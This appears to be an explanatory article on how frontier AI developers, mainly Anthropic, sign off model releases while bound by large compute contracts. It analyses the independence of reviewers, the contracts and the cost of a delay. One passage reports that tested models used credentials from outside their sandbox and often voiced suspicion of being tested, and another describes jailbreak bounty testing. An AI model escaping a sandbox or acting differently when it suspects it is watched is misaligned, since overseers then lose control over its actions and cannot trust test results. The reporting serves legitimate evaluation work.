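# Independent safety sign-off for AI releases when compute and customer contracts are already signed

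## What a release sign-off is and what makes it independent

A release sign-off is the recorded decision that an AI model is safe enough to release, or to use inside the company that built it. Sign-offs matter most for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, which companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build. These companies test a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it to the public. By then, they have often contracted for years of computing power and sold customers access. The people who sign off need to be independent, meaning that they can reach a judgement and enforce it without depending on those who gain from a particular answer. People disagree about whether they can stay independent once the company has signed these contracts.

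Much of the public detail comes from Anthropic. The prospectus it filed in October 2026, a document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, describes its contracts and how it releases models.

### From training to the public

The developer usually settles on a final version, then tests it, adds safeguards, reviews the evidence, decides whether to release it, and if so, releases it. In practice the steps overlap and some repeat.

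Researchers and engineers train the model and pick the version they want to ship. Their colleagues may already have been using it for some time. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the most advanced systems are often used inside the company first (internal deployment), and that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on this than about public releases. Testers do not always get the version that ships. The blogger thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, tested an early version of the model behind Anthropic's November 2026 release, and that this version was stronger at AI research than the one the company released.

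The developer's own specialists do the safety testing, often with some outsiders. Anthropic runs evaluations before release in areas where a model could pose catastrophic risks, according to its *Transparency Hub*. For the November release, which came in two versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design also tested the underlying model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). One of Anthropic's own tests put the model through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, where most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 39% for Mythos 5, released five months earlier. This large improvement is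 hard to interpret because the new versions' outputs also included suspicions of being tested more often than those of any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic concedes makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Engineers then add safeguards. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. In Fable, classifiers (programs that screen requests) block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research, and a less capable model answers instead. Mythos has looser limits, and organisations must apply to use it. Safeguards need their own tests. Before the June release of Fable 5, Anthropic had its staff attack them and ran a bounty programme that invited outsiders to do the same. More than 1,000 hours of these attacks produced no universal jailbreak (a single method that defeats the safeguards generally), and Anthropic judged the safeguards robust enough for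 general release, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026).

The review covers the model and its safeguards together. Ziosi and colleagues explain that risk-management standards call for a new assessment once the safeguards are in place, and that if the risk is still too high, the developer should add more safeguards, halt the release, or recall a model that is already out. Safety staff write up the reasoning, sometimes as a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Senior managers read it, and at some companies board members or outside reviewers do too.

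At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment and the resulting release plan are adequate, according to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*. Besides approving or rejecting the release, they can delay the model or restrict who gets it. In its report on the tests of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic describes the decision as one to release the model with a specific set of safeguards.

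A release sign-off has no fixed pass mark. thezvi complains that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data on each new model and then decides by intuition whether it has crossed a threshold. He agreed with the company's November judgements on biological weapons and on the risk of the model acting against its operators, but rejected its judgement on how far the model speeds up AI research. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release.

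Finally, product, sales and infrastructure staff open access to the model. They may open it to everyone at once or in a staged release, which starts with a small or vetted group. Mythos 5 went first to cyber defenders and infrastructure providers in a programme of roughly 200 partners.

### The rules and the promises

The people who sign off on a release use a safety framework, the developer's published rules on which risks it tests for and what must be in place before release. A developer that signs off against its own framework is using a standard that it wrote and can change. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company commits to keeping classifiers and other protections on models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic published the first such framework, and 11 other companies have since adopted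 similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In the first version, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. In February 2026 it separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following the recommendations on its own. It revised the text four more times by July.

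A compute commitment is a contract to buy or lease computing capacity over a future period. For example, Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Many of these contracts are take-or-pay, so the buyer pays for the agreed capacity whether or not it uses it. Anthropic's $31 billion contract with Microsoft is payable "regardless of actual usage", according to press coverage of the prospectus quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

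Developers accept such terms because they must book much of their capacity years ahead, before they know how much their customers will use, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explains. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) describes the risk that demand falls short and the developer pays for idle computers, and the opposite risk that the computers arrive late and customers go unserved. Anthropic's income is much less certain than its bills, which include a share of the roughly $895.4 billion in commitments that Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports for the end of September 2026. Most customers pay for what they use, NDTV Profit notes, while many infrastructure costs are fixed.

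### NASA's test for independent checkers

Spaceflight engineers faced the problem of independence long before AI developers did. Software that flies a crew needs to be checked by someone who didn't write it, a practice called independent verification and validation (IV&V). Even with its best engineers working on the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station, NASA found problems well after the systems had entered service. NASA's *IV&V Overview* uses a definition from the engineering body IEEE that divides independence into technical, managerial and financial. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) explains what each kind requires.

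Technical independence requires checkers who did not help build the system, who form their own understanding of it, and who use their own test tools or separately verify any they share with the developer. An outside institute with its own director and funds still lacks technical independence if it runs only the AI developer's test software without verifying it. If a fault in that software records a crash as a safe refusal, the institute will report the same clean result as the developer.

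Managerial independence requires that responsibility for checking sit outside the organisation that builds the system. The checkers choose what to examine, which methods to use, what schedule to follow, and which problems to pursue. A safety team with its own experts and tools, and a budget that the board fixed a year ago, still has no managerial independence if the head of product decides which risks it tests and when testing ends.

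Financial independence also requires the checkers' budget to be controlled from outside the organisation that builds the system. The National Research Council found that the safety and quality office at NASA's Johnson Space Center did not fully meet this condition. The office reported to the centre's director and not to the Shuttle programme, so the council judged it managerially independent. Contractors such as IBM wrote the flight software, so the office was not checking its own code. But part of the money for its checking came from the Shuttle Program Office, which could in principle have cut that funding. NASA now funds its checking programme from a separate directorate, but individual projects may still pay for services directly.

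A developer's in-house safety team comes closest to what the council called internal checking, where the checkers work for the same company as the builders and report to different managers. The council thought such a team kept some independence, subject to "the pressures of corporate profit and expediency", and liable to overlook whatever the whole company overlooks. It also saw an advantage. In-house checkers already know the system, and the US Air Force had found that the farther checkers stood from the developers, the later their findings arrived. Anyone who designs a sign-off has to trade distance against speed, and a fixed launch date pushes towards speed. (The council used "embedded" for checkers who report to the same managers as the builders. In AI, an embedded evaluator is an outsider with continuing, employee-like access, which is a very different arrangement.)

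The test has two limits when applied to AI releases. The only money it covers is the checkers' budget, so a safety team with guaranteed funds would pass even if its members' pay rose and fell with the company's share price. It also doesn't cover the launch date. In the council's version, the checkers set their own schedule only within that of the overall project, so they could satisfy every part of the test and still have no way to stop a launch.

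### Advising, delaying and refusing

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, insist on the difference between recommending a stop, requesting a delay, and stopping.

The power to advise is the power to report a finding and have somebody read it. Outside evaluators generally have only this power. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. Advice can still change a decision, especially if the adviser is free to publish, but the person who receives the advice makes the decision.

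Someone with the power to delay can hold a model back until a date passes or the company meets some condition. OpenAI announced in 2024 that a committee of its board could delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns. If management judges whether the condition has been met, it can end the delay when it likes, so Sharma wants companies to specify in advance what evidence triggers a pause and what must change before work resumes.

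A reviewer has the power to refuse if the model cannot be released until they agree, however long that takes. Before a rocket launch, controllers poll each station in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket without the person who said it having to win an argument first. If the chief executive can override a refusal, the reviewer only has the power to advise.

In a fast-moving industry, a long delay can amount to a refusal. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, so holding Fable 5 for five months would have come close to cancelling it. A reviewer with an unlimited right to refuse a release may also never use it if they work for a company that could not survive the refusal.

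### Does money already promised weaken the answer?

Sharma asks readers to imagine a chief executive who has promised delivery to customers and reserved computing capacity for a launch. The safety team wants more testing, the sales team wants the release, and the finance chief foresees a shortfall for the quarter.

One view is that the company settled this argument when it signed the contracts. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that new models drive customer usage and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases comes with staying at the frontier. When bills are fixed and revenue depends on releases, every week of delay drains cash. A take-or-pay bill is the same whether or not the model ships, but a company can leave it out of the decision only if it can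 pay the bill without the launch. Anthropic warned that slower growth than it expects could strain its liquidity and raise the risk of default under its financing agreements.

On this view, pressure can weaken a sign-off even when nobody overrules the safety team. The National Research Council observed that critical deadlines and tight budgets can push managers to cut back checking just when they should expand it. Where no pass mark exists, people who know the consequences of refusing a release can read ambiguous evidence generously and in good faith. Rosenbacke and colleagues extend the argument to the whole industry, saying that nobody is in a position to refuse because investors have bet on speed.

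The opposing view is that long contracts are a reason for caution, so the finance chief should side with the safety team. A developer that owes Amazon money until 2036 needs customers until then. Shipping six weeks early gains it perhaps six weeks of extra revenue, while an unsafe release could lose it years of business. A developer can keep selling its old model while it holds back a new one, but after a serious accident customers may not want either. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that it may discover some of a model's abilities only after release and then have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense". In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst says a failure could bring legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments and lost trust among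 business customers. The developer would still owe its take-or-pay payments throughout.

This second argument holds only to the extent that a developer bears the consequences of its own mistakes, and it bears only some of them. Anthropic warned that a serious incident with any company's frontier model could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Part of the harm from one developer's carelessness may therefore fall on its rivals, however careful they are. People outside the industry would bear the worst harms. The revenue lost to a delay also shows up in this quarter's accounts, whereas an accident may never happen, or may happen after the people who signed have moved on. Anthropic said in its prospectus both that it believes the market will reward safe systems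 and that the returns on its safety spending are unclear.

The first argument also has a weakness, because it depends on the assumption that the company needs this particular launch. If older models still sell well and the large payments aren't due for years, a delay of some weeks may cost little. It could cost much more if a contract obliges the developer to deliver a named model by a named date. The two views differ less about human nature than about what the developer has promised, to whom, and when it has to pay.

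## Listing what has been promised before the release

Somebody has to list the developer's contracts to find out what it has promised, to whom, and when it has to pay. Each contract gets a row recording the other party, the amount, the period, whether the developer can cancel, whether it must pay for unused capacity, and whether the contract names a future model or a release date. A last column records any other role that party has, such as investor in, rival to or distributor for the developer.

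A contract's dollar value is a poor guide to how much pressure it puts on a release. A $100 billion contract that the developer can leave on three months' notice may matter less to the people signing off than a $1 billion contract to deliver a named model by 1 March.

Outsiders rarely see the contracts. The next best source is a share prospectus, because a company that sells shares to the public has to disclose its large obligations. Early versions may omit the figures, so it helps to check which version one is reading. The National Law Review found that Anthropic left its table of contractual obligations blank through five confidential amendments and in the public filing of 26 October 2026, then filled it in on 2 November.

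Suppliers' filings can fill some of the gaps. SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity through May 2029. Willison (2026) quoted the passage in May, five months before Anthropic published anything. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, traced a twenty-year data-centre lease in Kentucky to a July filing by the landlord, TeraWulf. They also had to piece together the filings of four other companies to identify a company, with about $35 billion of debt, that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic.

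### Anthropic's commitments

Almost all of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic had committed by 30 September 2026 is for data centres and chips. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months and about $447.5 billion before the end of 2030, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). The rest is due from 2031 to 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised the total to $900.9 billion on 10 November, with $70.7 billion due in the same 12 months.

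The table below covers the seven suppliers with the largest stated amounts. The amounts come from the 2 November version, and most of the terms come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic cancel? | Owed even if unused? | Names a model or release date? | Other roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | About $161.2bn, plus interest | Five-year leases, some from 2026, more from 2027 | Only on default | Yes | None reported | Lender, guarantor, shareholder |
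| Google | At least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only for Google's serious, unremedied breach | Yes | None reported | Shareholder, lender, reseller, rival |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 | Monthly fee while the contract runs | None reported | Rival |
| Amazon | At least $110bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only for Amazon's serious, unremedied breach | Yes | None reported | Shareholder, lender, reseller, rival |
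| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only for Microsoft's serious, unremedied breach, or for capacity it fails to deliver | Yes | None reported | Shareholder, reseller, rival |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6bn | Into 2033 | In limited cases, such as late delivery | Billed as Nscale delivers | None reported | None reported |
| Lambda | About $41.3bn | Into 2034 | Partly: $34.9bn of it, if Lambda fails to secure its site in time | Not reported | None reported | None reported |

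Anthropic has almost no way out of its contracts with Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which together come to about $437 billion, a little under half of the total. Infobae reports that $213.8 billion of the total is subject to termination rights or to unmet conditions, such as financing, buildings or regulators' approval. Nearly a quarter of the total could therefore be canceled without Anthropic breaking a promise.

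The phrase "owed even if unused" also needs qualifying. Google's minimum works as a top-up. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," Anthropic told investors, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. But Sean (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic pays the three cloud companies only as they deliver the computing capacity. If a data centre opens a year late, its bills should start late as well.

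The column for models and release dates may be the most important in the table. The contract deadlines reported in the press bind the suppliers. For example, if Nscale, which rents out AI chips, can't supply its capacity on time, Anthropic may be able to leave the contract without liability, according to ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей*. On the terms reported so far, Anthropic could delay a model indefinitely without breaching any of the seven contracts, provided that it kept paying.

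### Why the published totals differ

Newspapers have put Anthropic's commitments at $518 billion, $807 billion and $895.4 billion. All three figures are defensible, and they differ mostly in what they include.

The $518 billion figure comes from a confidential draft that Reuters saw in September, and CNA carried the story. It covers six partners: Broadcom ($161.2 billion), Google ($111.1 billion), Amazon ($110 billion), SpaceX's AI unit (up to $84.5 billion), Microsoft ($31.4 billion) and the chipmaker AMD (about $20 billion). Anthropic described about 80% of the total as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Without SpaceX and AMD, the other four amounts also add up to about 80% of the total.

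MarketWatch calculated a total of $807 billion for Anthropic's computing arrangements on 26 October, the day the company first published its prospectus. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cautions that this figure mixes commitments with potential spending and isn't a total that Anthropic disclosed. Tom's Hardware separately calculated $782–807 billion, including $125–150 billion for Google-designed chips that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031, and $20 billion for AMD. Neither of those two arrangements has a fixed price.

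Anthropic's own figure of $895.4 billion is the largest of the three, even though it excludes both of those arrangements, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* explains. Subtracting the $170 billion of unfixed spending from the $807 billion and adding the $6.8 billion by which the Google contract had since grown gives about $644 billion, which is also the sum of the seven rows in the table. The other $250 billion or so of the $895.4 billion must come from contracts that Anthropic mentioned in October without giving a price, or signed around then. Some of it may belong to Anthropic Direct, a programme in which partners provide the buildings and power and Anthropic leases the computing capacity. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* puts lease payments for that programme at $125.2 billion.

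The figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's purchase commitments, which exclude leases, rose from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion nine months later. The most it might pay SpaceX rose from $84.5 billion in the September draft to $120.5 billion in October. A list made when safety testing starts could be wrong by sign-off, so each row needs a date. Each row also needs a note of whether the amount is a minimum, a maximum or an estimate.

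For a release planned in the next few months, the $69.8 billion due within the year is more useful than any of the totals, because a six-week delay has little effect on whether Anthropic can pay a bill in 2040.

### What customers have agreed to

Anthropic's customers have promised it much less than it has promised its suppliers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. Many of its customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been trying to move large customers into multi-year deals they can't cancel, offering lower prices in return for a minimum spend. By June it had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of services it had yet to deliver, less than it earned in the April–June quarter.

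If there is a promise about an unreleased model, it is probably in one of these longer deals, because a business that commits for three years will want to know what it will get in the third. Kahn doesn't report any such promise. The wording would matter, because a developer could meet a promise of "our most capable available model" with one it has already released, but a promise of a named model by June would require it to release that model on time.

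Anthropic also sells Claude, its family of models, through the cloud companies. A business can buy Claude through its existing Amazon, Google or Microsoft account, and the cloud company bills the business, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that these sales rose from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026. Each of the three companies therefore needs a second row in the list, as a distributor. The published accounts describe the distributors' fees but don't mention any promise to supply them with new models on a schedule.

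Government customers have powers that business customers don't. In February 2026 the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its technology. Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March. A judge in California ruled for the company, a judge in Washington sided with the government in a narrower case, and both sides are appealing. No release date was at stake, but a reviewer should still record what a government customer could do to a developer that disappoints it, as well as what the contract requires.

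Two customers accounted for roughly a fifth of Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026, and the five largest for about a quarter, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026), which drew on reports of a leaked filing. Sacra gives the same share for the top five over the first nine months of the year and adds that no single customer exceeded 10%.

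Suppose one of Anthropic's two biggest customers wants a new model before Christmas. Anthropic has no legal duty to supply one unless the contract requires it. But losing that customer could cost Anthropic close to a tenth of its revenue, and everyone in the release meeting is likely to know that. A list of only legal obligations would leave out this pressure, so the list should also include each customer's share of revenue and how much notice they have to give before leaving.

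### OpenAI, and the companies that own their computers

Most of what OpenAI has promised is not public. The company has filed its prospectus with the regulator confidentially, Tom's Hardware notes, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said it won't list its shares this year. Until it publishes the prospectus, outsiders have to rely on announcements and leaks.

The best-known figure is the $500 billion for Stargate, an infrastructure plan. OpenAI expects to share the cost with SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, according to CNA, so the figure doesn't show what OpenAI itself would owe, or when. The Information has reported an $18 billion financing problem in OpenAI's chip deal with Broadcom, which would finance production only if Microsoft agreed to buy roughly 40% of the chips. Microsoft backs OpenAI, so one of OpenAI's investors could decide whether Broadcom went ahead. The Information's report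 provides a counterparty, a rough amount and an entry under "other roles", but the period, the cancellation terms and whether the deal mentions a model remain unknown.

Those blanks aren't necessarily zeros. OpenAI's own reviewers should be able to fill them in, because the company's lawyers have the contracts. A sign-off procedure could require the lawyers to complete the list before each review.

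Google, Microsoft and Meta own much of the capacity they use, so their lists look different from those of companies that rent. They still need to raise large sums. Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and Hindustan Times reports that Meta was seeking as much as $95 billion in October. A company that owns its data centres owes money to builders, chipmakers and lenders, but it has no landlord to whom it must pay a yearly minimum. If Google holds back a model, it can use the chips for another product or rent them out. SpaceX trains its Grok models in the same group of data centres where it rents capacity to Anthropic, so it would still receive Anthropic's monthly fee if Grok were late.

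A developer that owns its data centres has more freedom to delay a release, though its shareholders will want a return on what it spent building them and may be just as impatient as a supplier. Owners also have a stake in other developers' releases. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes how Broadcom and Google have agreed to absorb part of lenders' losses if Anthropic, or the data-centre company Fluidstack, stops paying. Google would therefore lose money if Anthropic failed, even though the two companies compete.

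### How a contract can affect the release decision

A contract can put pressure on a release by setting a date, by requiring revenue, or by giving the other party a lever.

A contract sets a release date if it requires the developer to supply a particular model by a particular day. Refusing to sign off would then put the company in breach. None of Anthropic's reported contracts does this, but they do include dates on which bills begin. Microsoft's minimum started in November 2026, Anthropic expected full delivery from SpaceX in December, and more of the Broadcom capacity arrives in 2027. A finance department might well want a launch to coincide with one of these dates, but the reported terms don't entitle a supplier to insist on it.

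Revenue requirements are easier to miss because they needn't mention a model. Under a deal from March 2026, Anthropic can cover some of its lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion in convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can swap for shares. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that the notes normally carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13%, and Broadcom may convert the notes at 85% of the market price, so $850 million of debt would buy $1 billion worth of shares. If Anthropic had issued all $42 billion, the higher rate would add almost $1.7 billion a year in interest. Google has also tied $20 billion of promised investment in Anthropic to performance targets.

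The people deciding on a release can ignore a condition like this when revenue is far above the threshold, but if revenue is just below it with a month to go, a launch could determine whether the company meets the condition. The list should therefore include the threshold and the date on which the parties check revenue against it. Anthropic's fixed bills create a similar but looser requirement. To meet them, the company wrote in the prospectus, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

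The other party has leverage over the developer if it can do something the developer badly wants to avoid. Anthropic warned investors that suppliers could curtail, reprice or terminate its access to computing power, and SpaceX's right to leave on 90 days' notice is the clearest example. The large cloud companies can't leave as easily, but they have other ways to apply pressure. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $15 billion more, subject to conditions. Google has invested about $23 billion, in addition to the $20 billion that depends on targets. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude to their own customers, can see Anthropic's prices, and could steer buyers towards their own models. Anthropic acknowledged that these companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

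Suppliers that own Anthropic shares mostly have no votes. According to the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), strategic business partners are the main holders of its Class N shares, which have no voting rights except where the law requires them. cash.ch's *IPO/KI-Firma Anthropic setzt Ausgabepreis auf 83 Dollar je Aktie hoch (Kreise)* reports that Microsoft, Google, Broadcom, AMD, Nvidia and others agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares, also without votes, alongside the November listing. A supplier that wanted to influence a release would have to do it through capacity, prices, distribution or future investment.

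It isn't clear whether such a supplier would want to hurry a release or delay it. Google earns more from its shares in Anthropic and from its reseller fees when a new Claude model sells well, but it also makes Gemini, which might gain customers if the same Claude model came out three months late. Broadcom's interest is simpler because it doesn't sell a competing chatbot and could have to pay up to about $43 billion under a single guarantee if Anthropic stopped paying its leases. Hindustan Times and Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) both describe these overlapping roles at length, and neither reports a supplier using its position to hurry or delay a release. A supplier might still influence the timing without asking, if Anthropic's managers already know what it wants.

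## Working out what a delay would cost

With the list of contracts in hand, a developer's finance staff can estimate what it would cost to release a model later than planned. The sum has four parts:

cost of delay = revenue forgone − costs avoided − value of redirected capacity + contract penalties

Revenue forgone is what the developer would have earned from the new model during the delay, beyond what customers keep spending on older models. Costs avoided are expenses the developer doesn't incur because the model isn't out yet, such as rent for the computers that would have run it. The value of redirected capacity is what the developer gains by using those computers for something else. Contract penalties are any payments or discounts the developer owes for releasing late.

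How much a developer saves on computing during a delay depends on its contract. If it pays as it goes, it can wait until launch to rent the computers. Under a take-or-pay contract, it must pay whether or not it uses them, so it saves nothing.

The developer owes the take-or-pay bill whether or not it delays the release, though, so the bill isn't a cost of waiting. The delay does lose revenue that would have helped pay the bill, but the formula already counts that loss.

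### A six-week example

If a developer expects a new model to bring in an extra $500 million a week, delaying its release by six weeks would lose it $3 billion in revenue. If computing costs 55% of revenue, as it did at Anthropic in the first half of 2026 according to The Indian Express, running the model for those six weeks would have cost $1.65 billion in computing. The example assumes that no contract carries a penalty for lateness.

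| Computing contract | Revenue forgone | Compute costs avoided | Value of redirected capacity | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay-as-you-go | $3.0bn | $1.65bn | $0 | $1.35bn |
| Take-or-pay, capacity idle | $3.0bn | $0 | $0 | $3.0bn |
| Take-or-pay, half the capacity redirected | $3.0bn | $0 | $0.825bn | $2.175bn |

In the last row, the developer finds another use for half the computers and values that use at the price it pays for them. Take-or-pay more than doubles the cost of the delay, and redirecting half the capacity recovers half of that increase.

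The 55% is only a rough guide, because it includes training and research, most of which would continue during a delay. Tom's Hardware found that Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in those six months, or about 15% of revenue. If a pay-as-you-go developer avoided only that 15%, the delay would cost it about $2.56 billion, so a flexible contract may protect it much less than the table suggests. Computing's overall share of Anthropic's revenue also varies, rising from 48% in the second quarter to 58% in the third, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

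A delay avoids some costs regardless of the terms of the computing contract. Based on Tom's Hardware's estimates, Anthropic spent roughly 19 cents of each dollar it earned in the first half on partner fees and marketing. A developer that avoided all of these costs could subtract another $570 million from each figure in the last column.

The $500 million figure deserves the most doubt. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $1.3 billion a week, so the example assumes that one launch would add more than a third to the sales of a company that size. A sales team might reach such a figure by counting everything customers would spend on the new model, including money they would otherwise have spent on the old one. If $200 million of the $500 million would have come in anyway, the cost of the delay with idle computers drops from $3.0 billion to $1.8 billion. Whoever reviews the estimate should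 ask how much revenue would have come in anyway before debating the other figures.

### Other work for the computers

Anthropic is well placed to redirect computers set aside for a delayed model to customers waiting to use its existing models. It told investors that it runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and that customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply.

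That use could be worth more than the computers cost. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter. At that rate, the redirected half in the example would bring in about $1.7 billion, and the delay would cost about $1.3 billion, slightly less than under pay-as-you-go. This is optimistic because it assumes customers would buy that much more of an older model at the usual price. To avoid double counting, a developer that has already subtracted sales of older models from revenue forgone can't count them again as redirected capacity.

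Safety research is another possible use for the compute. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies shift compute from research that makes models more capable to serving customers and safety work. In their illustration, capabilities research falls from 64% of compute to 19%, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51% and research that doesn't advance capabilities rises from 4% to 11%. They want an independent auditor to check the reported split, since a company could hide or misreport some of its compute.

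They aim to slow AI development by about a year, a much bigger undertaking than filling a six-week gap, and they say they aren't very confident in any one detail. The illustration also requires customers to absorb nearly three times as much computing as before. But a delayed launch frees far less capacity than that, and if the safety team asked for six more weeks of testing, some of that capacity could run the tests.

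Research of this kind brings in no revenue, so valuing it at cost is a convention. The convention is fair if the developer would otherwise have bought the same capacity for the same work. If the research only keeps machines busy, it is worth less than it costs. Gradient Flow's *The AI Boom's Hidden Payment Schedule* mentions subletting the capacity as another option, though finding a tenant could easily take longer than six weeks.

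### Whether the company could pay its bills

People who argue against a delay sometimes say the developer can't survive one. That depends on its cash, so anyone with its accounts can test the claim.

Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 June 2026, which Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) round to $132 billion in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*. Three months later it had $131.8 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic owed $70.7 billion over the following 12 months, nearly all of it for computing. It could have paid that with no revenue and had about $61 billion left, enough to cover its other operating costs, which were roughly $8 billion in the first half of the year.

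A six-week delay would cost little compared with these sums. Even the $3.0 billion estimate is just over 2% of the cash. Anthropic went public in November and received about $79.4 billion from the share sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, plus $26 billion from business partners. Added to what it held at the end of September, that makes about $237 billion.

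A six-week delay in late 2026 would not make Anthropic insolvent, though it might spoil the quarter's results.

OpenAI may be in a weaker position. Gradient Flow summarises an analysis, based on OpenAI's own revenue plan, in which committed computing spending peaks at more than 200% of revenue in 2027. The analysis projects that without new capital, OpenAI's cash would turn negative in the first quarter of that year. If that is right, OpenAI has to keep raising money, and a late model during a funding round could cost it far more than six weeks of sales.

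### Weeks and years

The formula works best for short delays. For a year's delay with idle computers, it gives $26 billion ($500 million a week for 52 weeks), which Anthropic could also pay. But that figure is right only if customers keep buying the older models all year, and many of them are free to leave.

Anthropic's customers could also switch to OpenAI. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates that the two companies together take 86% of what businesses spend on connecting their software to language models. A business will probably stay through a six-week wait for a better Claude model, but if OpenAI's new models are better for a year, it may move its software over and won't necessarily move back.

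Anthropic also needs to grow to keep paying for its compute contracts. Its revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters. If revenue stayed at the third-quarter level, the company would take in about $68 billion over a year, slightly less than the compute bill alone. Payments then rise to an average of about $116 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030, according to the schedule in the 2 November prospectus. Anthropic could survive a year without growth by spending its savings, but it would then have less cash to meet the larger bills.

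For a long delay, finance staff need a forecast in which each extra week costs more than the last. Nobody has published one, and deciding when the weekly cost starts to climb takes judgement. Even a three-month delay probably needs such a forecast, because Anthropic replaced Fable 5 after five months.

### Whether investors and suppliers would put up with it

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in July 2024 that a company that can afford a delay might still be unable to choose one. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* compares that argument with what has happened since.

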